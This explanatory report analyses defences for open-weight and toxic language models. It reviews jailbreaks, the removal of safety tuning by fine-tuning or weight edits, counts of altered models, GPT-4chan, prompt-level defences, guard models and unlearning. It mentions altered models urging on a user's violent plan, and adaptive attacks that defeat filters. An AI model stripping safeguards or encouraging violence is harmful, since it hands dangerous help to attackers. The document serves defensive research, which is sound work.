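# Defending toxic and open-weight language models when attackers hold the weights

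## Open weights, toxic models and who controls the parameters

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People use language models to answer questions, draft documents and write code, but they can also use them to harass, defraud or injure others. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful output. Most safeguards assume that an honest party runs the model and that the model already tends to refuse harmful requests. Both assumptions regularly fail. Developers publish capable models for anyone to download, other people alter those models until they comply with nearly every request, and a few people train models on hateful text from the start. Someone who wants harmful output may then have a complete copy of the model, including its safeguards, and can change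 it at will.

### How a model learns to refuse

In a language model, layers of simple processing units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and large models have billions of these weights. Together they determine what the model outputs for a given input. The model has no separate list of facts or rules that someone could open and edit.

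Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has most of the finished product's knowledge, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or produce more questions in the same style.

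Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it is far cheaper than the initial training. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger one. Developers fine-tune a base model to make it a usable assistant, which includes safety tuning to make it refuse dangerous requests. People write or rate replies to such requests, and training rewards refusals and penalises compliance, adjusting the weights until refusal becomes the likely output. Refusal is a learned pattern, stored in the same weights as the model's other behaviour. More training can reverse it, often at little cost, because safety tuning mostly suppresses a behaviour without removing what produces it.

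A company that runs a commercial chatbot usually adds a guard model, a separate classifier that screens inputs and outputs. The company can also keep records of use and close a customer's account. Customers send text to the company's servers and get text back, while the weights stay on those servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, since most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. This distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

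Downloaded weights come without the company's control over the surrounding product. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone with access to the model can trivially switch it off. Nobody can monitor use centrally, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The downloader can also tamper with the model, which means changing its weights or internal activations so that its safeguards stop working. The best-studied form of tampering is harmful fine-tuning, which is further training that makes a model comply with harmful requests or gain a harmful capability.

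### Three kinds of harmful output

"Harmful output" covers three things that have little in common technically. The first is offensive language, such as slurs, insults and hate speech, where the text itself is harmful whether or not anyone asked for it. The second is compliance with harmful requests, such as helping someone who asks for help with a fraud or an attack. The third is hazardous knowledge, which is technical information the model is able to provide, for instance about dangerous pathogens, that would bring a capable reader closer to causing mass harm.

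Offensive language and compliance are propensities, or things a model tends to do, while knowledge is a capability. A model can have either without the other. One that always complies but has learned no virology will answer questions about pathogens badly, while a knowledgeable model that always refuses will reveal nothing until someone removes the refusal. The Financial Times reported an example of the second kind in May 2026, in an article that The Irish Times ran as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Financial Times journalists removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. The altered model then replied to questions about weapons that the original had declined. Those replies do not prove that the model knew the correct answers, but ten minutes of alteration is unlikely to have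 added new knowledge of chemistry, so whatever the model could say on the subject was very probably in the weights when Meta released them.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Casper and colleagues reviewed attempts to make models safer by removing selected material from the training data before a model learns from it. They read the early evidence as suggesting that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can build durable safeguards, but that filtering for simpler propensities such as toxicity or refusal does not. A plausible reason is that a model needs a great deal of text to acquire a working knowledge of virology but very little to acquire an insulting tone, so it can relearn the tone from a handful of examples. Even for knowledge, the evidence is mixed. The same review cites one developer's filtering that had no useful effect, and failures on narrower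 scientific topics.

Some harms do not fit neatly into this scheme. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, told NPR that he was jarred by the enthusiasm of altered models, which praised a user's violent plan and urged the user on. NPR's report, which ran as WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, also quotes his worry about people with no other social contact. A model can encourage a violent plan without using slurs or supplying dangerous facts. Such encouragement belongs with compliance because it is a tendency of the model, and removing knowledge would not change it.

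### Two questions, four cases

From here on, a toxic model is any model that readily produces harmful output, whether nobody ever safety-tuned it, it learned from toxic data, or someone altered it to comply with harmful requests. A defender needs to know whether the model starts out toxic or inclined to refuse, and who holds the weights. Someone holds the weights if they can run and change them without going through anyone else's controls.

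| Situation | Who the defender is | What the adversary can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender holds the weights, and the model tends to refuse | The company that trained the model and runs it | Send prompts, including jailbreaks (inputs that get a safety-tuned model to produce what its training taught it to refuse) | ChatGPT |
| Defender holds the weights, and the model does not tend to refuse | An operator who runs a base, toxic or altered model and wants to limit its output | Send prompts, which meet only the barriers that the operator has added | A service offering altered models for security testing |
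| Adversary holds the weights, and the model tends to refuse | The developer, who can build protection into the weights only before release | Run the model without filters, tamper with it, pass the result on | Meta's Llama 3.3 |
| Adversary holds the weights, and the model does not tend to refuse | Hosting platforms, websites and authorities, all of them outside the model | Use the model as it comes, or train it further | GPT-4chan, 2022 |

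Much of the public discussion of AI safeguards concerns the top row, where the company sees every request and can correct its mistakes, and the adversary can reach the model only through a text box. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model. This gives an adversary more ways to attack, but the company still handles the training data and can inspect it.

An honest operator can unintentionally end up with a model that does not refuse harmful requests. Tse and colleagues cite findings that ordinary fine-tuning on benign, commonly used datasets can gradually remove a model's safety tuning. A firm that downloads a safety-tuned model and trains it on its own customer correspondence may therefore make it less safe. But because the firm holds the weights and can retrain them, it is in a far better position than a developer whose model is already on a stranger's computer.

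That developer's defense depends entirely on what it did to the weights before publication. The relevant measure is tamper resistance, the effort an attacker needs to undo a safeguard while keeping the model useful. This measure does not apply in the bottom row, where the weights contain no safeguard and the person who published the model may not have wanted one.

### GPT-4chan

The best-documented example of that last situation dates from June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available language model, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist material. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022) puts the training set at 3.3 million threads. The project took roughly three months, according to the online AI magazine The Gradient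 (2022). Kilcher then used the model to run bots on the same board, where they wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours.

He also published the trained weights on Hugging Face, a hub where people share AI models, along with code for running the model on a server. He did not release the code for the bots. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread KCramer opened on the model's page, one participant described giving the demonstration version four harmless tweets and getting extreme content back three times. Four trials are too few to prove much, but the results are consistent with Kilcher's documentation, where he warned that offensive output was very likely.

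Hugging Face's chief executive wrote in that thread that the company disapproved of the experiment but had decided, after much internal debate, to leave the model up. He argued that the page carried clear warnings, that the company had disabled the in-browser demo, and that researchers could learn from the model. He also noted that GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-J and the larger GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient pointed out that all of these models scored worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test, so a slightly better score probably meant that fine-tuning had made the model forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly. Within days Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled it. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

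Kilcher challenged his critics to name one concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-J, the older GPT-2 or "a simple database of swear words" did not. The Gradient replied that he had saved others the work of making such a model, and that the lack of a documented victim after a few days showed nothing. Both points have some force. The forum dataset was already public, so anyone with the skill could have repeated the fine-tuning, but most people who might want a hate-speech bot lack the skill or the patience. The two sides disagreed about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools, but neither measured it.

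A later project shows that a model's place in the bottom row of the table depends more on how it is released than on its training data. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* rebuilds the GPT-4chan idea on Qwen 2.5, a newer open-weight model from Alibaba, but its developer grants access case by case to researchers, institutions and safety teams it can verify as legitimate. If the vetting works, adversaries can't get a copy to run.

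### How many altered models there are

GPT-4chan was a curiosity in 2022, but four years later there are thousands of toxic models, and the typical one is a safety-tuned model that somebody has altered. In the May 2026 piece carried by WXXI News, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose makers had removed refusal by one particular method of editing the weights, up from about 600 in 2024. According to a separate finding from NCITE, models altered this way now outnumber those altered by other methods on the site.

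The Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, cited figures from Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the creator of one removal tool. He said the tool had been used to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that they had been downloaded 13 million times. Weidmann has an obvious interest in the tool's popularity. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a newer figure of more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with at least one of three tags that signal missing safeguards. This figure and NPR's do not form a trend, because NPR counted models made with one method and this count covers three tags.

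10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the most careful count, found 12,360 relevant repositories on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, but only 3,471 were original altered models. Another 8,164, about 2.4 for every original, were compressed copies that other people had repackaged to run on ordinary computers, and the rest were merged models and harmful datasets. These figures have an unknown error because 10a Labs relied on a single pass by an AI classifier with no human check. They still allow a rough test of Weidmann's claim. After his tool appeared, the output of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, or some 1,500 in four and a half months by all methods combined. His figure of 3,500 by May therefore either includes repackaged copies or reflects a steep further rise, unless 10a Labs missed a great many originals.

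An earlier academic count was much higher. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number of new ones per month grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The March 2025 figure is nearly ten times the monthly average of originals that 10a Labs found for a period including that month, and the gap must come largely from what each team counted and how it searched. Lin and colleagues also report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which is raised by a few very popular models. The tenth most popular had over 2.5 million.

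A model labelled "uncensored" does not always comply with unsafe requests. 10a Labs cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 uncensored models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The safest reading of all these numbers is that several thousand distinct altered models are in circulation, that people have downloaded them many millions of times, and that nobody knows how many of those people meant harm. 10a Labs classed 25% of 1,643 applications that use such models on the code-sharing site GitHub as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

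### Where the definitions strain

A base model that nobody has safety-tuned is toxic in the broad sense, even if its developer chose the training text with care. It is classed this way because it has no refusals for a defender to strengthen, although it has no particular leaning towards abuse and merely continues whatever text it gets. If a developer publishes a base model next to its safety-tuned version, an adversary who wants compliance can start from the base model and skip the step of removing refusals, so making the tuned version harder to tamper with protects little. Hazardous knowledge is separate from refusal, and a developer who filtered the pretraining data well could publish a base model that refuses nothing but contains little dangerous information.

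Security specialists who test a company's defences need to reproduce what attackers do, but safety-tuned models often decline to help. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to altered open-weight models for this purpose, including a version of GLM-5.3. Its co-founder says he wants defenders to be able to move as fast as possible. Critics expect misuse, and the company has not yet put robust identity checks in place, though it offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits. The model is toxic under the definition used here, but this doesn't imply that the customer is an adversary, because defenders and adversaries can use the same weights for different purposes.

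The same service shows that the four situations apply to a particular copy of a model. The company holds the weights it runs and can filter what its customers receive. But anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a customer the company turns away can alter their own copy. Good controls on the service would limit misuse there but not misuse of downloaded copies.

Theft can move a model from the top row of the table to the third, because a closed model becomes an open-weight model for whoever steals its weights. Such a model is on average more capable than those that developers release on purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, and some developers have made no public commitment on security.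 A stolen model could also be less well protected than a published one. Developers of closed models rely heavily on filters, monitoring and account bans, which don't apply once the weights run outside the company's servers. Unless the developer had prepared the weights to withstand attackers who hold them, the thief would face only ordinary safety tuning, the same kind of barrier that the Financial Times removed from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes.

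## Prompt-level defences and what they assume

Most research on protecting language models concerns jailbreaks, and many of the resulting defences leave the weights unchanged. A prompt-level defence inspects, changes or adds to the text that goes into a model. An operator can install one in an afternoon, even for a model it cannot retrain. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides these defences into detecting suspicious prompts, perturbing prompts, and adding a protective system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's text. The designers of these defences mostly assumed an honest operator and a model that already tends to refuse.

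### Detecting suspicious prompts

By 2023 researchers had shown that an automated search could find strings of near-gibberish which, attached to a harmful request, made safety-tuned models comply. Such strings look nothing like ordinary writing, so a filter can look for oddness. The usual measure is perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. A model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. To score a prompt $X$ of $|X|$ tokens, the filter averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

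$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1})$$

The filter blocks the prompt if this average exceeds a threshold $T$. A windowed version scores short stretches of the prompt separately, so a long fluent passage can't hide a garbled one.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set $T$ at the highest perplexity of any request in a standard set of plainly worded harmful prompts. The filter therefore let all of these prompts through, relying on the model to refuse them unaided. It caught practically every garbled attack on five models, but it also blocked about 6% of ordinary harmless prompts, or 9% in the windowed version, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter used alone.

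A perplexity filter does little to stop attacks written in readable language. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) confirmed this for instructions hidden in material that a model retrieves, such as an email. It also notes that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity and may set off false alarms. The filter adds almost no computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

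### Perturbing the prompt and taking a vote

Garbled attack strings are also fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in such a string could cut its success rate to below 1%, whereas an ordinary request usually survives a few typing errors. SmoothLLM, the defence they built on this, works as follows:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a random $q$ per cent of the characters in each.
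2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge, which can be a simple search for a tell-tale phrase or another language model, marks each response as harmful or harmless.
4. If more than half of the responses are harmful, the user receives one of the harmful ones. Otherwise the user receives one of the harmless ones.

The last step can return a harmful response, which may seem strange in a safety measure. This seldom matters for a safety-tuned model, because most copies of an attack no longer work and so most responses are harmless.

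Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model gives a harmless response to one altered copy. For an odd number of copies, the probability that the user receives a harmless response is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the model goes back to refusing if and only if $k$ or more of the string's characters change.

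In tests without the defence, the best-known attack of the time succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, an early open chat model, and 51% of the time on Meta's Llama 2. With more than six copies and the most effective kind of character change, both figures fell below 1%. Even two copies reduced them to about 14% and 3%. Against an attack written in readable language, the defence only roughly halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defence has to run the model once for each copy, and the character changes make ordinary answers worse. With twenty copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a variant that rewords the copies while keeping their meaning, to lose less accuracy.

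Robey and colleagues were optimistic about SmoothLLM's efficiency, since the attack needed about 256,000 queries to produce one string while the defence needed twenty or fewer. They also tried an attack adapted to SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. However, *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which adaptive attacks, designed with the defence in mind, mostly succeeded more than 95% of the time against SmoothLLM and perplexity filtering.

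### AlcaTRAz

Reš and colleagues' defence, also called AlcaTRAz, replaces random changes with a learned rule that inserts punctuation marks at set relative positions in the prompt. It changes each prompt only once, so the model has to answer only one version. They found the rule through an evolutionary search over 105 generations of 50 candidates, keeping and recombining those that most reduced compliance with 230 training prompts.

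They then tested it on 33 open-weight models and 22 types of jailbreak. Another language model graded each response to a harmful request from 0 (no answer) to 10 (a complete answer). The average grade fell from 6.65 to 4.48. The share of responses graded 0 to 2 rose from 6.1% to 50.1%, and the share graded 8 to 10 fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. Answers to 1,120 short harmless questions remained almost as useful, with their average grade falling from 8.62 to 8.35.

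More than a quarter of the attacks therefore still got a full or nearly full answer. The same grader guided the search and scored the final test, so the rule may partly exploit that grader's quirks. Reš and colleagues also did not compare their rule with random punctuation under the same budget, so it is unclear whether the learning contributed anything. They acknowledge both problems.

The AlcaTRAz paper explicitly states its threat model, the list of attackers the defence is meant to stop. It tests the defence against attackers who do not know it is present, and claims no protection against one who knows the rule. The threat model also excludes fine-tuning and changes to the model's internal representations, which are the main ways of tampering with a downloaded model. All 33 tested models are free to download, but AlcaTRAz can protect only the copies whose operators install it.

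### Protective system prompts

System prompts that tell a model to put safety above helpfulness, or to decline when in doubt, make it refuse more often. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) sets out two possible reasons. The instruction might help the model recognise harmful requests, or the model might already recognise them and the instruction might only make it more likely to refuse.

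Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this on 13 models using signal detection theory, a method from psychology for separating how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $FA$ the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

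$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

A higher $d'$ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more of everything.

System prompts mostly moved $c$. It averaged 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. The prompts had smaller, inconsistent effects on $d'$, which differed widely between models. With $d'$ held at 2.46, the average under the answering prompts, lowering $c$ from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 75% to 82%, and mistaken refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 6%. So a system prompt adjusts how readily the model uses an ability it got from training. The three most advanced models in the study answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result rests mainly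 on the ten open-weight ones. All 13 were trained to follow instructions, and none was a toxic model.

### Guard models

A guard model also works outside the weights of the model it protects, but it is itself trained to recognise harmful text. An input guard classifies the user's prompt, an output guard classifies the response, and the operator blocks whatever either one flags. Yi and colleagues classify guards as model-level defences, although a guard leaves the protected model unchanged. Most open guards are language models. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current ones have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need a graphics processor to run at a usable speed.

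The strongest published evidence comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a list of permitted and restricted topics, had language models generate examples from it, and used these to train an input guard and an output guard. After every token, the output guard estimates whether the complete response will be harmful, so the system can stop an answer partway through. The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single method that would get ten dangerous questions answered. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One apparent success exploited an implementation error that let through up to 128 tokens after the guard had flagged the response.

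The prototype refused far too many harmless requests. In automated tests of a later version, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of types not used in training, compared with 14% without the guards. It refused an extra 0.38% of real user traffic and needed 23.7% more compute. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes guards that evaluate a response in the context of the conversation and run a more compute-intensive check only on content that a lighter one has flagged.

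An output guard has an advantage over an input guard, because an attacker can disguise a question more easily than a useful answer. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that guards were nearly always more accurate when they judged a case as a response than as an input. For WildGuard, an open guard, the score rose by 0.32 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study tested guards on applying written rules to scenarios, not on catching jailbreaks, so the size of the gain may not carry over to jailbreaks.

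### An adversary who runs the model can leave the defence out

All of these defences are separate from the model itself. The perplexity filter, the vote, the extra punctuation and the guard run before or after the model, and a system prompt is text that somebody has to supply. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. With an open-weight model, that person can be the adversary, who can simply run the model without them.

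Even a guard that never made a mistake would protect nothing on a machine where nobody had installed it. Leaving out a filter takes no work, whereas the Financial Times needed a few minutes to remove the refusals from Llama 3.3. For this reason, Casper and colleagues leave output filters off their list of open research problems specific to open-weight models.

Jain and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attacker with the weights of an open or leaked model could fine-tune its refusals away and would then not need jailbreaks. They concluded that defenders should concentrate on attackers who lack access to the weights, as with ChatGPT. That was a reasonable way to limit a study, but good results within those limits are no evidence of how well a defence works on downloaded models.

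An adversary who downloads a safety-tuned model and runs it without filters still faces the refusals trained into its weights. But that adversary can try jailbreaks indefinitely, with no company to notice the attempts or close an account, and can tamper with the weights if the jailbreaks fail. Protection trained into the weights would last only until someone changed them, so how long it lasts depends on how well the model resists tampering.

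### A toxic model has no refusal to restore

Most prompt-level defences also fail when the model is toxic, even if an honest operator holds the weights and keeps every defence switched on. These defences restore the model's normal response by counteracting whatever stopped it from refusing, but a toxic model normally complies with harmful requests.

Jain and colleagues happened to test this when they tried paraphrasing, a defence in which a second language model rewords every prompt before it reaches the protected one. The rewording destroys garbled attack strings. They measured how often three models complied with harmful requests:

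| Model | Plain request | Request with attack | Request with attack, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing returned Vicuna and Guanaco almost exactly to their rates of compliance without an attack, which was an excellent result for Vicuna. Alpaca complied with nearly every plain request, so undoing the attack could barely reduce its compliance. Its small improvement, from 95% to 88%, came from ChatGPT, the safety-tuned model that did the paraphrasing and sometimes replied with a refusal of its own. These are small models from 2023, but the pattern follows from how the defence works and does not depend on their age.

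The same reasoning applies to SmoothLLM, where we can calculate the effect. Suppose that the model answers nine altered copies of a harmful request independently, and that every harmless response is a refusal. By the formula above, the model refuses most of the copies about 99.9% of the time if its chance of refusing each one is 90%, and about 0.1% of the time if that chance is 10%.

| Chance of refusal per copy | Chance that most of nine copies refuse |
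|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

A vote strengthens whichever tendency the model already has. The model in the last row would refuse one time in ten without SmoothLLM and about one time in a thousand with it, so the defence would make the output more harmful, and adding copies would make it worse still. The calculation concerns repeated answers to a single request. If a model instead always refused one particular request in ten and never refused the other nine, the vote would change nothing.

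The concept of a k-unstable attack also does not apply to toxic models. Such an attack uses a string that works until enough of its characters change, after which the model refuses. A toxic model complies with or without the string, so changing any number of characters will not make it refuse.

An operator could set the vote so that a single harmless response out of nine is enough. If each copy has a 10% chance of being refused, at least one of the nine is refused about 61% of the time. But the defence then depends entirely on the judge that marks responses as harmful. An operator with a reliable judge could use it as an output guard and block harmful responses directly, without the extra computation of running perturbed copies.

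Perplexity filters fail on toxic models because operators set the threshold at a level that lets plain harmful requests pass, and a user who wants something harmful from a toxic model has no reason to write any other kind. AlcaTRAz probably fails too, although Reš and colleagues ran no test to isolate toxic models. Their results suggest this because the models answered harmless questions almost as well with AlcaTRAz's added punctuation as without it. A toxic model treats a harmful question much like a harmless one, so the punctuation should affect its answers just as little.

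It is unclear whether protective system prompts work on altered models. Many of these models still follow instructions, so some may obey an instruction to decline harmful requests, but a base model that merely continues text may not treat it as an instruction at all. The available evidence is not encouraging even for ordinary models. In a comparison by Reš and colleagues, a system prompt that ranks safety above helpfulness lowered the average grade for harmful requests only from 6.65 to 5.98, while the grade for harmless questions fell from 8.62 to 5.70. None of these tests settles whether such prompts do better or worse on models deliberately altered to comply.

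### Guards and the honest operator

A guard model avoids the second failure because it doesn't depend on the protected model's refusals. Sharma and colleagues generated the harmful training examples for their guards with a model tuned for helpfulness but not for safety, which makes it toxic in the sense used here. A company that runs an altered model for security testing, or a laboratory that studies one, therefore gains protection from a guard. This is an exception to the claim that defences outside the weights do nothing for a toxic model.

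However, a toxic model leaves the guard as the only real defence. If a guard catches 95% of harmful responses and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, 5 harmful responses get through per 1,000 harmful requests when the model refuses 90% of those requests, and 45 get through when it refuses 10%. To bring the second figure down to 5, the guard would have to catch about 99.4%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a family of open input guards, similarly calls a single guard "a single point of failure". It recommends a small, fast guard for every request, a larger one for uncertain cases, and human review where doubt remains.

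The guard must also cover the relevant harm. Anthropic's later version targeted chemical weapons, so it would be of little use to someone running a model like GPT-4chan. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, notes that developers often struggle to find a classifier that suits their needs. ShieldGemma, for instance, screens for hate and harassment, but the proceedings list it as English-only.

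Some guards depend on the model they protect. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), the guard adds a label and a short explanation to a risky prompt and passes both to the model, which still writes the answer. If the model is safety-tuned, this may reduce needless refusals. A toxic model can ignore the advice, so its operator needs a guard that blocks risky prompts.

### Defaults and hosted copies

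People rarely change default settings, so a filter shipped with the weights would probably stay on for most users. Casper and colleagues consider such filters valuable to release. A filter that stays on can prevent accidental harm, such as an abusive reply in a small firm's customer service tool. The same review notes that the use of open-weight models is difficult to track, so it is hard to establish how many users keep the filter on.

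But the argument from defaults is weakest for the people who matter most here, those who want harmful output, because they have a reason to change the setting. The less skilled among them can download one of thousands of models that others have already altered. It is also unclear whether filtering is the default. The weights run without a guard, and adding one means downloading and running a second model with billions of parameters. Many people who run a model on their own computer will therefore have no filter unless they choose to add one.

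Hosted copies are a stronger exception. Any company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, including the service that sells access to an altered GLM-5.3, can filter what its customers receive, though not what people do with copies they download. Such filtering can stop a lot of casual misuse, particularly of models too large to run on an ordinary computer.

### Which defence helps in which case

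An adversary who holds the weights can leave the defence out, even if the model refuses well. A toxic model has no refusal for the defence to restore, which is a problem no matter who holds the weights. The table applies both points to the four cases. "Left out" means that the adversary can run the model without the defence, so it offers no protection against that adversary.

| Defence | Defender holds the weights, model tends to refuse | Defender holds the weights, model is toxic | Adversary holds the weights, model tends to refuse | Adversary holds the weights, model is toxic |
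|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Helps against garbled attacks, not readable ones | Fails, because plain harmful requests pass | Left out | Left out |
| Paraphrasing | Helps against garbled attacks | Fails, apart from refusals by the paraphrasing model | Left out | Left out |
| Perturbation with a vote (SmoothLLM) | Helps, but adaptive attacks mostly succeed | Fails, and can reduce refusals further | Left out | Left out |
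| Learned punctuation (AlcaTRAz) | Helps in part; untested against adaptive attacks | Probably fails | Left out | Left out |
| Protective system prompt | Helps somewhat, with more mistaken refusals | Uncertain | Left out | Left out |
| Guard that only advises the model | Can help | Depends on whether the model heeds the advice | Left out | Left out |
| Guard that blocks inputs or outputs | Helps, with the best evidence of any defence here | Helps, but every mistake by the guard reaches the user | Left out | Left out |

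## Suppressing a behaviour versus removing it

When a change to a model's weights stops it from giving harmful answers, the change may have removed the model's ability to produce them or only suppressed it. Either result is often acceptable if the operator keeps the weights private. But someone who has downloaded the weights can try to reverse the change, which is much easier if the ability was only suppressed.

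### A test with a control model

Suppression stops a behaviour from appearing but leaves what produces it in the weights. After removal, the model would have to learn the behaviour afresh. To find out which has happened, researchers can train the changed model to show the behaviour again and compare it with a control, a similar model that never had it. Let $n_{\text{changed}}$ and $n_{\text{control}}$ be the numbers of training steps the two models need to reach the same level. The ratio

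$$r=\frac{n_{\text{changed}}}{n_{\text{control}}}$$

is near 1 after removal and far below 1 after suppression, with partial removal in between.

The control requires pretraining a second model without the relevant data, which is expensive. Many studies leave it out and report only how quickly a behaviour returned. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that this figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a behaviour returns within a hundred steps, the model might have retained the knowledge, or it might have learned the subject anew in that time.

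They also give a stricter definition for single facts. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after the change. The change has fully removed the answer only if the mutual information between the two is zero:

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

One example is the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model's knowledge of this fact were perfectly removed, its weights would look the same as if the true year had been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. Researchers cannot directly measure how much information about the fact remains in a real model's weights, so they estimate it by trying to recover the fact.

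A low benchmark score does not show that a capability has been removed, because a benchmark measures only outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages until their outputs nearly matched. A Korean test would have given both the same poor score. But when the researchers trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same pace as the English-only one. The same thing happened when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

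A slow return does not prove removal either, because the attack may have been weak or the change may have made the model harder to fine-tune on anything. Deeb and Roger tested one method built to resist fine-tuning. After a wider search than usual, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A finding of removal therefore holds only for the attacks researchers have tried.

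### Safety tuning as a thin layer

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023; a different team from the one that tested paraphrasing) examined the internals of small models before and after fine-tuning, using artificial tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string. Fine-tuning usually added a small, localised modification, which the researchers call a wrapper, on top of the abilities from pretraining. It rarely altered those abilities. In some cases, disabling only 5 to 15 of the model's processing units restored the old ability.

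They then ran a version of the test with a control. They pretrained models to write short children's stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control's pretraining data contained no twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for the control and for one of the six fine-tuned variants, chosen because it started at the same level as the control.

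| Training steps towards twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

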